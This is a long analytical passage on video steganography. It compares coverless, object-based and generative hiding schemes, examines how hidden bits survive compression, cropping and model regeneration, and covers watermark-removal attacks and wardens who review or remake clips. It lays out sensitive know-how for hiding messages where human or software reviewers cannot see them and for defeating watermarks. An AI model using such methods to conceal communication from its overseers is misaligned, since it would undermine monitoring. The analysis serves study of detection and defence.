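A sender can control every detail of an animated backdrop, but not of ordinary footage. Pan, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *A video coverless information hiding algorithm based on semantic segmentation*, avoided this problem by leaving the footage unchanged and computing bits from what it already showed. *Coverless Video Steganography based on Maximum DC Coefficients*, which appeared a few months later, calls their method the first coverless scheme for video.

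Semantic segmentation means giving every pixel a category, such as wall, table or person. Pan and colleagues trained a small neural network to do this and then treated each frame as follows:

1. Divide the labelled frame into a grid of three by three blocks.
2. In each block, find the commonest category and the share of the block that it fills.
3. Go through the nine blocks in order and compare each share with the one before. Write 1 if it is at least as large and 0 if it is smaller.

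Nine blocks give eight comparisons and so eight bits. In a frame from the kitchen clip, the shares might be 90, 70, 75, 60, 60, 80, 55, 50 and 95 per cent, which gives 01011001. The category does not affect the result, so a block that is 80 per cent wall counts the same as one that is 80 per cent woman.

A viewer can see the wall and the woman but would struggle to say whether one block is 60 per cent wall and the next 61. The data is therefore carried by visible things, but through differences that people don't perceive. Moving the cup might or might not change an encoded bit, and nobody could tell by looking. If the bit depended on whether the cup stood left or right of the sink, a viewer could see the difference.

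At 25 frames per second, eight bits per frame would nominally give 200 bits per second, but neighbouring frames look alike and mostly yield the same string. Pan and colleagues therefore also count how many different strings a collection of videos can produce. According to *Coverless Video Steganography based on Maximum DC Coefficients*, their method produced 242 of the 256 possible eight-bit strings from DAVIS-2017, a research collection of 90 short videos. With 12-bit strings it produced only 1,752 of 4,096, so a sender would often be unable to find the string a message required.

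Pan and colleagues then damaged the frames and counted how often all eight bits came out unchanged. After light JPEG compression, at quality 90, 88 per cent of frames still gave the right string, and at quality 70, 77 per cent did. Under the weakest Gaussian noise they tried, a fine random grain over the whole picture, the figure fell to 31 per cent. A 64-bit message needs eight frames. If errors occur independently in each frame and the sender adds no error correction, the whole message survives about 37 per cent of the time at quality 90, 13 per cent at quality 70 and less than once in 10,000 attempts under the noise.

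These results cast doubt on the idea that meaning is inherently robust. Three older methods for still images, which rely mainly on low-level properties of the picture, did better than the semantic method in every test by Pan and colleagues. At JPEG quality 70 they scored between 91 and nearly 100 per cent. A person would still have labelled a slightly grainy wall as a wall, but the network often labelled the damaged frame differently from the original, and small changes in the shares were enough to flip a comparison. Pan and colleagues suggest that their network was too small and had too few training pictures. It had reached 75 per cent accuracy on the pictures set aside for checking, even though its training had included noisy and compressed pictures. A message carried by content survives only as well as the receiver's software can recognise that content, and a method based on whether something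 is left or right of the sink tolerates far more error than one that compares shares.

*Coverless Video Steganography based on Maximum DC Coefficients* uses brightness instead of recognition. Its method divides a frame into blocks and each block into 16 smaller parts. A part scores 1 if its brightness exceeds roughly 85 per cent of the brightest part's. The table compares the two methods on the same collection of videos. The figures for the brightness method come from the block size that performed best in these tests.

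| Damage | Pan and colleagues | Brightness method |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 90 | 88.3% | 99.4% |
| JPEG, quality 70 | 77.2% | 98.3% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise (0.001) | 83.3% | 97.9% |
| Speckle noise (0.01) | 49.6% | 93.3% |
| Gaussian noise (0.001) | 30.6% | 95.2% |

Pan and colleagues did not test video compression, which nearly every online clip undergoes. With large blocks, 98 per cent of the brightness method's strings survived light compression with HEVC, a widely used standard, and 92 per cent survived heavy compression. With small blocks, the figures were 94 and 79 per cent. After the loss of 30 frames, between 89 and 94 per cent of strings were still readable, because additional software worked out which frames were missing. But turning the picture by ten degrees left only about a fifth of the strings intact, and shifting it sideways and down left even fewer, since every block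 then covered a different part of the scene.

A scheme published in 2021 used motion instead. Its designers first considered an example similar to the kitchen code, in which a baby walks across the screen, with a step on one foot meaning 0 and a step on the other meaning 1. They rejected it because anyone might understand and crack the code, software had trouble recognising steps, and the capacity was too low. They chose a numerical summary of the directions in which pixels move from one frame to the next. Dividing each frame into four parts and using eight directions per part yields 32 bits per pair of frames. In a 16-bit version, about 97 per cent of strings survived most of the damage that the designers tried, though Gaussian noise again did more harm. The scheme gained capacity by no longer relying on the meaning of the movement, which a viewer could have followed.

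### What the index gives away

Schemes that compute bits from existing videos have a more basic problem than noise. The receiver must know which frames to look at and in what order. In Pan and colleagues' scheme, the sender therefore transmits an index number, a video name and a frame number for each piece of the message. In their worked example, frame 25 of a file called Walking.avi yields the string 00000001, and its entry begins with the number 2. Because the index lists strings in order from 00000000 upwards, the 2 appears to stand for 00000001. If so, a warden who knew the numbering could read the message without opening the videos.

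Leaving out that number would not solve the problem. The sender and receiver use a library of videos that both can reach online and that exists before the sender has a message. The library works like the novel in a book cipher, where a list of page and line numbers picks words from a book that both parties own. Because the novel doesn't change with the message, the list has to carry all of it. Likewise, 256 different eight-bit messages need 256 different index entries of at least eight bits each, so the video adds no capacity.

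In practice, the index entries are much longer than the pieces of message they point to. *Coverless Video Steganography based on Maximum DC Coefficients* proposes a measure called relative effective capacity, the number of different strings a scheme can produce divided by the length of an index entry in bits. For eight-bit strings, Pan and colleagues' scheme produces 242 strings and scores 12.1, which implies that each entry takes 20 bits. The brightness method produces 256 strings and scores 12.2, which implies 21 bits. In both cases, the sender transmits at least two and a half bits of index for every bit of message.

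The measure obscures this because it counts strings, not bits. Going from 8 to 12 bits per string raises the brightness method's score about fifteenfold, from 12.2 to 180.1, but the message carried by each 21-bit entry grows only from 8 bits to 12. The same paper warns that coverless steganography becomes pointless when the side information is too long, such as 10 bits for a 20-bit message, yet its own scheme uses more than five times that proportion.

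The brightness method sends the videos along with the index, but having the videos does not necessarily help a warden find the message. One of the method's test clips contains all 256 eight-bit strings, so a sender could transmit that clip every day with a different message and change only the index.

Both papers propose encrypting the index so that the warden can't read it. Pan and colleagues add that an attacker would also need the same trained network to recover the bits. But an encrypted index attached to a video reveals that the two parties have a secret, which is the fact the system was meant to hide. If the sender could pass the index unnoticed, they could send the message itself the same way, using fewer bits.

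*A Robust Coverless Video Steganography Based on the Similarity of Inter-Frames* (2024) treats the large amount of side information as a security problem of the whole approach and claims to have overcome it. Any real solution has to encode the message in the choice or order of the videos the sender transmits. This channel has low capacity, since choosing one of 90 videos conveys at most 6.5 bits, so a 64-bit message would take at least ten videos.

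### Objects that a viewer could name

The still-image method in *A Dynamic YOLO-Based Sequence-Matching Model for Efficient Coverless Image Steganography* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to a carrier that people would recognise, because it uses the main object in a picture. The software detects objects with YOLO, a fast detection network, and discards any that fill less than 15 per cent of the picture. It then keeps the object that YOLO identifies with the greatest confidence, if that confidence is above 50 per cent. A viewer would usually give the object the same label, such as "dog" or "bus".

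Each label specifies a way to shuffle a secret sequence of 10,000 bits that the receiver already holds. The sender searches all the shuffled versions for the longest stretch that matches the next part of the message, then sends a picture whose main object indicates the right shuffle, together with the position and length of the stretch.

Liu and colleagues report a capacity of 19 bits per picture with about 200 pictures. Those pictures supplied 50 usable labels, so the sender could search 50 shuffled versions with 10,000 starting positions each. That gives 500,000 places to find a match, and log<sub>2</sub>(500,000) is 18.9, which explains why matches of about 19 bits turn up. The picture only tells the receiver which of the 50 versions to use, so it carries at most 5.6 bits. The starting position carries 13.3 bits and is sent in the separate list. The side information therefore carries about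 70 per cent of the message, before counting the length of each stretch.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they hide the information indirectly in the keys and not in the pictures. They present this as a way to use fewer pictures, since by their calculation several earlier methods would need at least 524,288 (2<sup>19</sup>) to reach the same capacity. Those methods need one picture for each possible string because the pictures carry the whole message. The relevant figure for judging what visible content can hold is 5.6 bits per picture, which is still more than the kitchen clip's three bits per shot.

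Liu and colleagues' method, which relies on recognisable objects, recovered 61 per cent of the message after they rotated the pictures by 30 degrees. Four methods based on brightness and similar properties recovered less than 2 per cent, because rotation moves the pixels but leaves the objects recognisable. Cropping 20 per cent off the edges left 90 per cent of the message readable, while the same amount of cropping at the centre, where the main object often is, left 57 per cent. The method recovered 80 per cent on average across all the crops, rotations and shifts.

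Weak Gaussian noise reversed the order, with the object method recovering 67 per cent of the message and three of the four older methods recovering more than 95 per cent. The object method averaged 87 per cent over seven kinds of noise, filtering and scaling. The weak point was the detection network, as it was with Pan and colleagues' walls and tables. A person looking at the noisy picture would probably still have seen the dog. Detection networks have improved since these experiments, so the figures are better read as a measure of the software of the time than as a limit on what content can carry.

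A series of images chosen for their main objects might show a dog, a bus, a pizza and another dog, with nothing to connect them. *Coverless Video Steganography based on Maximum DC Coefficients* reports a questionnaire that showed recordings of someone sending unrelated images, related images or a video through a messaging program, and asked which was the most suspicious. Of 242 respondents, 58.7 per cent chose the unrelated images, while the video was most often rated the least suspicious. These answers suggest that video makes a good cover, but respondents were judging the act of sending, so the questionnaire did not test whether they would have noticed a code in what the video showed.

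### From a message to a scene

Selection schemes date from a period when software could not produce scenes on demand, so a sender had to find a suitable one. In *AI-generated video steganography based on semantic segmentation*, Lin, Luo and colleagues (2024) reversed the procedure of Pan and colleagues, who labelled the regions of an existing video and computed bits from the labels. Lin's group starts with the bits, works out a set of labels that would yield them, and uses a network to generate a video from those labels.

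The labels form a map in which each number stands for a category, such as road, car or sky. A video-to-video model fills in the map with realistic surfaces and light. The receiver segments the finished video to recover the map, then computes the bits from it. Lin and colleagues describe two ways of linking bits to labels, one based on the mix of categories in each block and the other on average pixel values.

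To encode a 0 at one point in the kitchen scene, the sender might draw a map in which the table fills 70 per cent of one block and the wall fills 60 per cent of the next. The generator would then paint a table and a wall to fit the map. This provides what Craver's scheme lacks, a procedure for turning a chosen string of bits into an acceptable picture. It also removes the need for an index, because the video itself carries the message. The receiver needs to know how the sender divided the frame and how many bits each frame holds, but the two parties can agree on this once for all later messages.

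The drawback is that the sender must now make the scene believable, which real footage already was. Most arrangements of labels make no sense, such as those that put sky below the road or a table in midair. A layout that changed with every frame would make the furniture swell and shrink. If the sender kept one layout for each shot and used a three-by-three grid, the 15 shots of the kitchen clip would carry a nominal 120 bits, or 2 bits per second. As with the cup, the usable amount would be lower, in this case because real kitchens restrict the layout.

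Lin and colleagues report good visual quality, security and robustness against various kinds of noise in their abstract, but give no numbers. Good visual quality does not make a scene plausible, since a sharp, well-lit picture can still show a kitchen that no one would build. Only people who know kitchens, or a model of what kitchens look like, could judge whether the scene is plausible.

Text-to-video models have since made the label map optional, because a prompt can ask for the cup on the right in plain words. The 2025 and 2026 systems discussed here instead used the new generators and encoders to store far more data where viewers could not see it.

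### "Semantic" systems with an invisible carrier

In engineering, "semantic" often refers to features, the internal numbers that a neural network uses to represent a picture and from which it can rebuild that picture. A small change in these numbers may not change how a person would describe the picture. One system from 2024 hides its message in such features while a network swaps one face for another. The swap visibly changes the content, but a person cannot read the message from the new face.

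*SemCovert* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) goes further and hides one whole video inside another. It uses semantic communication, in which the sender transmits compact features instead of a conventional video file and the receiver's network reconstructs the picture. An added network blends the features of the secret video into those of the cover. An ordinary receiver decodes the blend and sees only the cover. An authorised receiver has a second network, the extractor, which separates the secret features and passes them to the decoder. The extractor works on the transmitted features, which a reviewer watching the reconstructed cover video does not see.

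Cao and colleagues measured picture quality by peak signal-to-noise ratio, a pixel-by-pixel comparison of two pictures in decibels, where higher numbers mean a closer match. The recovered secret video scored 27.7 decibels, compared with 30.3 for a video sent openly through the same system. Three earlier hiding methods, including the face-swapping system, scored only 15 to 17 because the encoder discarded most of the hidden data as irrelevant to the picture. With this encoder and a decoder trained to match it, data hidden in the features the network uses to represent meaning survived compression better than data hidden in pixel changes. The result doesn't show whether messages carried by objects in a scene, such as cups, would also survive.

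When every five-frame chunk carried hidden video data and the connection was good, a neural network trained on labelled examples could tell blended features from ordinary ones. Cao and colleagues responded by using only a random selection of chunks. As they used fewer chunks, the detector's performance approached chance. Using every chunk also lowered the quality of the cover from 31.2 to 28.5 decibels, while using a fifth of them lowered it by less than one decibel. All of these tests rely on software and numerical scores. Cao and colleagues show sample frames and find no visible differences in them, but they did not test this with independent viewers.

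SemVideoSte, a 2026 system by Meng and colleagues, hides bits in a generator's latent values and needs no secret video or existing cover. It uses guidance, the setting that determines how strongly the prompt steers the picture. At the last of 50 steps, the system calculates two versions of the latent values, one with much more guidance than usual and one with much less. At each selected position, it takes the value from the first version to send a 1 and from the second to send a 0. The receiver recreates both versions and checks which is closer to the received value.

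The software uses only positions that survive encoding and transmission and where the two versions clearly differ. In preliminary tests on eight prompts, a strict choice of positions gave 781 bits with 99.94 per cent recovered correctly, and a looser one gave 3,995 bits with 99.58 per cent. The main test averaged more than 2,200 bits per clip, or about 27 bits for each of the 81 frames.

To recreate the two versions, the receiver needs the prompt and a secret token that fixes the generator's starting noise. An eavesdropper without the token recovered about half of the bits, no better than guessing. Meng and colleagues assume that a trusted centre has delivered the prompt and token safely. This side information is easier to justify than the selection schemes' index, because it neither contains the message nor grows with it. The video does carry the bits, though not in the scene that the prompt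 describes.

Speech falls between the cup and the latent value in how easily a reviewer can read the code. *Steganography Beyond Space-Time* (2025) describes a scheme that alters the words a person in a video speaks. These words are as open to inspection as the cup, since every listener can hear them and a transcript preserves them, but listeners can't hear which other words the speaker might have used. If a speaker says "large" where "big" was equally likely, the choice carries one bit and gives a reviewer no reason for suspicion. A reviewer who suspects the cup can list its alternatives, since the sink has only two sides, but the alternatives in speech change at every word and depend on everything said before, so reading the code also requires a model of the language.

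The table compares the systems by the features that matter to a human reviewer. "Bits" is the stated capacity, including any part of the message that is actually in the index.

| System | Carrier | Bits | What the receiver needs | Tests | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craver and colleagues | Raindrop positions or column hues; visible | Hundreds per second | Key and software for the animation | Robustness argued, not measured | None |
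| Pan and colleagues | Share of each block filled by its main category; objects visible, shares hard to judge | 8 per frame | Video library, same network, about 20 index bits per 8 bits of message | JPEG, noise | None |
| *Coverless Video Steganography based on Maximum DC Coefficients* | Relative brightness within blocks; not readable by eye | 8 per block in most tests | Index of about 21 bits per 8 bits of message | HEVC, noise, cropping, rotation, lost frames | 242 people, on the manner of sending only |
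| Motion scheme of 2021 | Directions of pixel movement; not readable by eye | 16 to 32 per pair of frames | Video library and index | Noise, video compression | None |
| Liu and colleagues | Main object in a still image; visible | 19 per image, at most 5.6 of them in the image | 10,000-bit key, label list, position and length of each match | Cropping, rotation, noise | None |
| Lin and colleagues | Layout of a generated scene; visible | No figure in the abstract | Division of the frame and bits per frame | Noise | None in the abstract |
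| Cao and colleagues | Encoder features; invisible | A whole secret video | Trained extractor | Channel noise, trained detector, deliberate attacks | None |
| Meng and colleagues | Latent values; invisible | Over 2,200 per clip | Prompt and secret token | Channel noise, eavesdropper, detection software | None in the abstract |

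## Whether the message survives compression, editing and regeneration

A video service that receives the kitchen clip may compress it, shrink it, crop it for phone screens, correct its colours, change its frame rate, shorten it or regenerate it with a model. Compression hardly affects the cup, the light or the cuts, while regeneration can change all three. The claim that semantic channels survive re-encoding therefore holds only for the milder operations, and the point where it fails depends on the carrier. The table lists the operations roughly from least to most damaging. Its entries are deductions from how the kitchen code works, not test results.

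| Operation | Object placement | Colour palette | Shot length | Event timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | Survives | Shifts slightly | Survives | Survives |
| Resizing | Survives unless the object becomes too small | Survives | Survives | Survives unless the event becomes too small |
| Cropping | Lost if the object or its reference point leaves the frame | Average may shift | Survives | Lost if the event leaves the frame |
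| Colour grading | Survives | Lost if an editor matches the shots to each other | Survives | Survives |
| Frame-rate change | Survives | Survives | Coarse codes survive, frame-exact ones fail | Same as shot length |
| Re-cutting | Survives in the remaining shots, but later bits move | Same as object placement | Lost in trimmed or removed shots | Lost if the start of the shot changes |
| Regeneration from a description | Lost unless described | Lost unless described | Lost unless described | Lost unless described |

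### Compression, resizing and cropping

Colour is the carrier most vulnerable to encoding. Hampapur, Hyun and Bolle (2001), in *Comparison of Sequence Matching Techniques for Video Copy Detection*, converted videotape into several digital formats and found that the main hue of the same face differed by 13 degrees on the colour wheel between two of them. Amber lamplight and blue daylight are much further apart than that, so the kitchen's warm and cool shots would still be distinguishable. A code with 16 evenly spaced hues would fail, because a shift of just over 11 degrees is enough for one hue to be mistaken for the next. Converting a file that is already digital should shift colours less than digitising a tape did in 2001.

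Hampapur and colleagues also tested three ways of recognising copies of *Star Wars* from short clips: comparing colours, comparing directions of movement, and ranking the blocks of each frame from darkest to brightest. With clips of about ten seconds, colour matching gave 23 per cent false matches and missed 18 per cent, while brightness ranking gave no false matches and missed 0.5 per cent. They conclude that relative properties survive encoding better than absolute ones. By the same logic, a sender would do better to make a shot warmer or cooler than the previous one, rather than aim for a fixed colour. However, the test exaggerates the weakness of colour as a carrier, because some of the errors arose from different scenes sharing a colour scheme. That makes a clip hard to identify but doesn't stop anyone from seeing whether it is warm or cool.

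Resizing matters only for small objects. A cup 60 pixels wide in a high-definition frame shrinks to 5 pixels in a frame 160 pixels wide, where a viewer might take it for a stain. Cropping is more serious, because converting a widescreen picture to an upright one of the same height for a phone keeps only 32 per cent of its width. If the crop follows the woman, it may show the cup without the sink, so the receiver can't tell which side of the sink the cup is on.

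Invisible watermarks, hidden signals that identify where a video came from, often fare worse under the same treatment. *Erase the Mark, Preserve the Motion* (Liao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven of them and measured bit accuracy, the share of a watermark's bits that its decoder reads correctly, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Cropping the video to the centre of the frame reduced all three watermarks designed specifically for generated video to between 0.50 and 0.52. The same crop would have left a cup near the middle of the picture intact. Another of the watermarks, TrustMark, kept an accuracy of about 0.99 after the crop. *Video Signature* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also reports near-perfect detection of its video watermark after cropping.

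### Grading, frame rates and cuts

Colour grading can erase bits carried by the palette. Making the whole clip warmer preserves the difference between warm and cool shots, but editors more often adjust neighbouring shots until they match, which removes the difference that carries the bit. Matching the shots in the kitchen clip would remove 15 of its nominal 45 bits, but only 3 of the corrected 21.

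A service can change the frame rate in two ways. It can keep the running time and resample the frames, which moves every cut to the nearest new frame. This ruins a code based on single-frame counts but not one based on the difference between 3 seconds and 5. It can also play 24-frame film at 25 frames a second, which makes everything run 4 per cent faster. The kitchen's shots then last 2.9 and 4.8 seconds and remain easy to tell apart, but a receiver who reads lengths to the nearest half second would misread every shot of 6.5 seconds or more, about 15 per cent of shots at the illustrative values used earlier. A receiver who knows the original frame rate can correct this by multiplying each length by 25/24.

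Re-cutting does far more damage, because removing one shot shifts all the later bits out of position. Numbering the shots would solve this, but a number from 1 to 15 takes 4 bits and each shot holds only 3. The receiver could instead try all 15 places where a shot might be missing and keep the version that makes sense. The message needs at least 7 spare bits for this, about 4 to locate the gap and 3 to replace the lost shot.

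Watermark designers face the same problem. *SIGMark* (2026) lists poor resistance to changes in timing as one of two critical weaknesses of existing marks for generated video. Huang and colleagues put the same message into every frame and recover it by majority vote, because an editor may drop or shuffle frames. A sender who uses shot lengths can't repeat the message in every frame, since each shot has only one length.

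### Shot timing as a fingerprint

Copyright enforcement provides independent evidence that shot timing survives re-encoding. In 1999 Piotr Indyk and colleagues at Stanford University proposed finding pirated films on the internet by the intervals between their scene changes. The method needs no added mark because the editor's cuts already form a pattern, but it works only if a pirated copy keeps roughly the same pattern as the original.

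Hampapur and colleagues call shot lengths "a weak signature" of limited use for identifying video, though they did not include the method in their tests. The weakness may come from how little information a short clip contains, rather than from shot lengths being easily altered. Ten seconds of film contain about two complete shots, whose lengths give about 8 bits at the illustrative rate of 4.1 bits per shot. Picking out one place in a feature film of 2,000 shots takes 11 bits, so the clip would match several places by chance. A longer clip would avoid this. A hidden message can still get through if the sequence of shot lengths isn't unique, as long as the receiver can measure it.

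*Caught Red-Handed*, a later paper, also relies on timing. Its temporal feature finds copied passages despite the changes in picture and timing that are common in pirated videos. On 27 hours of video from social networks, it performed much better than earlier techniques, most of which worked poorly on real copies. But a copy detector has an easier task than the receiver of a message, because it compares a suspect video with a library of originals and can tolerate several wrong shots if the rest match. The receiver has no original and needs every bit, or enough redundant bits to correct the errors.

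The receiver's software must also find the cuts. If it missed one cut in 20, it would find all 14 cuts in only 49 per cent of kitchen clips. With one miss in 100, the figure rises to 87 per cent. Gradual transitions are easy to miss, and a camera flash can look like a cut. A missed cut is easy to notice in the kitchen code, because it produces an apparent shot of 6, 8 or 10 seconds when none should last longer than 5. A person can then look for the missing cut by eye. In a code with many possible shot lengths, the merged shot could be mistaken for a valid one.

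### Sending a public key in plain view

A robust channel can be useful even if it carries very little, because two parties can create a shared secret just by exchanging public keys. In the Diffie–Hellman method, each party picks a private number, computes a public key from it and sends that key to the other. Each then combines the other's public key with their own private number, and both get the same result, which is the shared secret. A warden who reads both public keys can't feasibly compute the secret.

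A warden who can also alter messages can replace each prisoner's public key with her own, establish a separate secret with each of them, and read and re-encrypt everything they send each other. The supraliminal channel in *On Public-Key Steganography in the Presence of an Active Warden* addresses this danger because the warden can read it but not change it. The prisoners use it alongside an ordinary steganographic channel, which can carry the rest of their conversation once they can protect it. Since a slow visible channel can help them set up a much faster hidden one, a limit of 45 bits a minute on the visible channel is a poor guide to how much they can eventually exchange.

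The time needed depends on the size of the key. Craver and colleagues suggest blocks of 4,096 bits for a Diffie–Hellman exchange. Sending one block through an iChat backdrop at 300 bits per second would take 14 seconds. Kitchen clips would take an hour and a half at their nominal rate and over three hours at the corrected one. Newer methods based on elliptic curves need only about 256 bits, or 6 to 12 minutes of kitchen video from each party.

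### Why a few errors are enough

The most serious objection to this scheme came from Craver's own group. In 2009 they described a simplified model, the coin-flip channel, which keeps the iChat backdrops' requirement that every bit look like a fair coin toss. The warden reads every bit and can flip a small fraction of them. Because the parties share no key, she knows exactly how the receiver will decode the stream.

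Error correction normally protects a message against a few flipped bits. A sender might repeat each bit three times, so that 0 becomes 000 and 1 becomes 111, and the receiver takes the majority. But a warden would notice that the bits repeat in threes. For the stream to look random, the sender must use all eight three-bit strings equally often and send a 0 as 000, 001, 010 or 100. In three of these four cases, a single flip can then change the message. For example, 001 can become 011, which the receiver reads as 1.

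Longer strings help little. If the majority value of 101 random-looking bits encodes one message bit, the majority is usually narrow, and the warden needs only four or five flips on average to overturn it. With 10,001 bits she needs about 40, and with a million about 400. The number of flips grows with the square root of the length, so the share of the stream she must damage falls from 4 per cent at 101 bits to 0.04 per cent at a million.

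Li and Craver (2011), in *A square-root law for active wardens*, proved a general limit of this kind. Without a shared key, the number of errors needed to derail a message grows no faster than the square root of the cover's length, so spreading a message over more material makes it less robust. They conclude that a warden can postpone the first exchange indefinitely with a vanishingly small error rate, and they question whether a supraliminal channel can physically exist. A visible cup may be very hard to misread, but an exchange that takes hundreds of cups fails if the warden can change a few of them.

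Public keys are especially vulnerable because a single wrong bit produces a different shared secret. In the kitchen example, trimming one long shot in a 12-minute exchange would be enough to cause this. The reversed compression program described earlier, which matches the habits of honest film-makers, can spread the error, because one altered choice can change how the receiver reads all the later ones.

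The limit is less absolute in practice. Craver and colleagues propose that both parties keep sending fresh public keys until one from each side arrives intact, then confirm success by exchanging short checksums. If the warden spoils half of all blocks, this takes four rounds on average, because both keys have to survive. The warden can prevent the exchange only by interfering constantly, so a service that occasionally trims a shot for unrelated reasons would only delay it.

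*A square-root law for active wardens* acknowledges that its law does not apply to parties who share a key in advance. They can use encryption to hide their error correction, as the iChat system does. For example, a sender could repeat one bit 10,001 times and scramble the copies with the key. The warden would see random bits, but the receiver could unscramble them to recover the copies. The warden would then have to flip 5,001 bits instead of 40.

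Against such parties, a warden must do extensive damage. If she redraws half of the kitchen's choices at random, a quarter of all choices come out wrong, since half of the redrawn ones match the original by chance. By Shannon's formula for a noisy channel, each choice can still carry 0.19 bit, or 8.5 of the nominal 45 bits per clip. That is enough to specify a date within the next year, though error correction needs many clips to approach this rate.

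### Regeneration and invisible marks

A warden can change many details at once by having a model remake the material. Researchers have studied this mostly as a way to remove watermarks from images. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025) defines a regeneration attack as passing an image through a generative model that adds no watermark, while preserving the image's meaning. A successful attack therefore removes the watermark but leaves scene content, such as the position of a cup, unchanged, which limits what these experiments can show about semantic channels.

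Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) described the basic regeneration method in *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*. They convert the marked picture into a compressed representation, add random noise to destroy the mark, and use a model to reconstruct a clean picture. They tested four types of mark on 500 photographs and 500 generated images. Regeneration removed three of them more than 99 per cent of the time. The fourth, StegaStamp, changes the picture more than the others do. Only a diffusion model with a lot of added noise could remove it, and this also lowered the picture's quality.

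The accompanying proof explains the difference. Let Δ be the distance between the marked and unmarked pictures, which is the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes. Let L be the factor by which the conversion stretches or shrinks that distance, and σ the strength of the noise. Telling a marked picture from an unmarked one after the attack is then at least as hard as deciding from a single number whether it came from a bell curve centred on 0 or one centred on

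LΔ/σ

where both curves have a standard deviation of 1. If the noise equals the converted distance, the ratio is 1, and a detector that wrongly flags 1 per cent of clean pictures can catch at most 9 per cent of marked ones. This holds for any detector, including ones that nobody has invented yet. *Diffusion-Based Image Editing for Breaking Robust Watermarks* (2025) also contains a formal analysis, which concludes that marks made of pixel changes cannot survive an idealised form of diffusion regeneration.

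The guarantee requires a lot of noise for visible choices because Δ is large. In a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, an invisible mark that changes each pixel by about 1 per cent of the brightness range has a Δ of about 5. Moving a cup of 40 by 40 pixels that is 40 per cent brighter than its background gives a Δ of about 23. If the conversion treats both changes alike, hiding the cup's move takes over four times as much noise as hiding the mark. That much noise would also make many other things in the kitchen harder to tell apart. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend marks that alter a picture's content but keep its meaning similar, and found that one such mark, Tree-Ring, resisted their attacks better.

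*CSGuard* (2026), which ties an image watermark to the features that represent the picture's meaning, supports the same conclusion. Its detector still found the mark in 87.5 to about 91 per cent of cases after regeneration. Neither mark can be read by eye, so these results support the durability of visible choices only by analogy.

Results for video depend heavily on the attack. According to *MarkNull* (2026), older image attacks applied frame by frame left more than 90 per cent of the bits readable in watermarks that shape a generator's starting noise. A newer attack defeated the same watermarks. Liao and colleagues, who used other video generators, found the older attacks more effective. The diffusion attack of Zhao and colleagues reduced two of the three watermarks designed for generated video to chance and the third to between 0.63 and 0.71. *SPDMark* (2025) reports that its watermark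 remained detectable when an attacker regenerated some of the frames, although bit accuracy fell as the share of regenerated frames rose.

Liao and colleagues designed an attack that works on the whole clip at once. It applies the same simulated 8-degree turn to every frame, extracts a moving stick figure of the main subject, adds a moderate amount of noise and has a video model reconstruct the sequence. The attack reduced average bit accuracy to 0.505 across eleven watermarks and 200 generated videos. The rebuilt videos also scored higher for consistency of subject, background and movement than those from five other attacks.

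The kitchen code would probably survive this treatment, because the model works from a noised copy of the original that retains the layout of the scene, and nothing directs it to move the cup, change the lamp or add a cut. The study did not test visible messages, so this is an inference. The inference is weakest for event timing, because the rebuilt videos scored only 0.19 out of 1 on a test of whether actions happen in the right order, although that was the best score of the six attacks.

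Stronger regeneration begins to alter content. When Liao and colleagues replaced the original with pure noise, they removed little more of the watermarks, but the subject's identity became noticeably less stable. The supplement to *WaTeRFlow*, a study of watermarks in pictures that a model turns into video, shows a picture of a fire hydrant animated with two amounts of movement. The hydrant stayed in the video at the usual setting but had disappeared by the last frame at a higher one, so a message that depended on it would have been lost.

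*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) makes a broader argument that does not depend on pixel distance. It assumes an attacker who can judge whether an output is still a good answer to the prompt and can make small random changes that often keep it good. The attacker keeps only the changes that preserve quality. If enough such steps can lead from any good answer to any other, the attacker ends up with a nearly random good answer, and a detector that rarely flags unmarked outputs will rarely flag this one.

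Unlike the proof of Zhao and colleagues, this argument extends easily to the cup's position. If the prompt asked only for a woman making tea, a clip with the cup on the left is as good as one with the cup on the right, and a long series of accepted changes would eventually make the position random. The argument fails if the position matters to whoever judges quality, or if the available changes never move a cup. A warden can therefore rely on these changes to destroy a message only if it is carried by details she is willing to lose.

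### Remaking the kitchen clip

The service can produce a random acceptable video more directly by keeping only a description of the original. Suppose it writes "A woman fills a kettle, waits for it to boil and makes tea in her kitchen" and has a video model generate a new video from that sentence. The model has no information about the earlier choices of cup, light and shot length. The receiver can still read 45 bits from the 15 new shots, but they are unrelated to the message, so only about half will be right by chance. Error correction can't recover the message, because the sentence contains none of it.

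When a model regenerates a video from a text description, how much of the message survives depends on what the description includes. If it mentions evening lamplight, the model will probably make the light warm, and a bit encoded in that warmth may survive. A full shot list with positions and timings would preserve the whole code. The story also survives, so a sender could still use the choice between tea and coffee, or the sequence of places that Anderson and Petitcolas hid in a plot. Wartime censors faced the same limit when they reworded messages, because they had to keep the meaning.

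Ordinary editing can remove much of the message with less work than regeneration. A service that trims every shot to 3 seconds and matches the colours throughout removes 16 of the clip's 21 corrected bits. Trimming shortens the clip to about 45 seconds and may cut off the end of an action. To remove the last 5 bits, the service has to move the cup, crop it out or remake the shots that show it.

A service that remakes the clip must also trust the new model, which makes the same kinds of choices as the original sender and could hide its own message in them. Even if the model is trustworthy, the customer gets a different video. This may be acceptable for a stock clip of someone making tea, but an advertiser whose logo faces the camera may care which side the cup is on. In a repair guide, the viewer may need to know the position of a valve, and a security recording with a redrawn door and a new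 time of entry is worthless as evidence.

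## Experiments on what human viewers notice

Regenerating every video would spoil many that carry no hidden message, so a service might prefer to have people pick out the suspicious clips first. A reviewer watching the kitchen clip could miss the message because she doesn't see which side of the sink the cup is on, because she sees the cup in every shot but doesn't notice that it moves, or because she notices the moves and blames a careless editor. To catch the message, she has to see the detail, compare it across shots and judge that the variation is a message. Most experiments on film viewers test only one or two of these three tasks.

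The results also depend heavily on the instructions. Simons (2000), in *Current Approaches to Change Blindness*, distinguishes incidental tasks, in which people don't know that anything will change, from intentional tasks, in which their job is to find changes. Divided-attention tasks fall in between, because people know about possible changes but have other work to do. For a reviewer who is checking a clip for violence or stolen footage, noticing a hidden message is an incidental task. If her employer also asks her to watch for hidden messages, it becomes a divided-attention task.

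### Continuity errors

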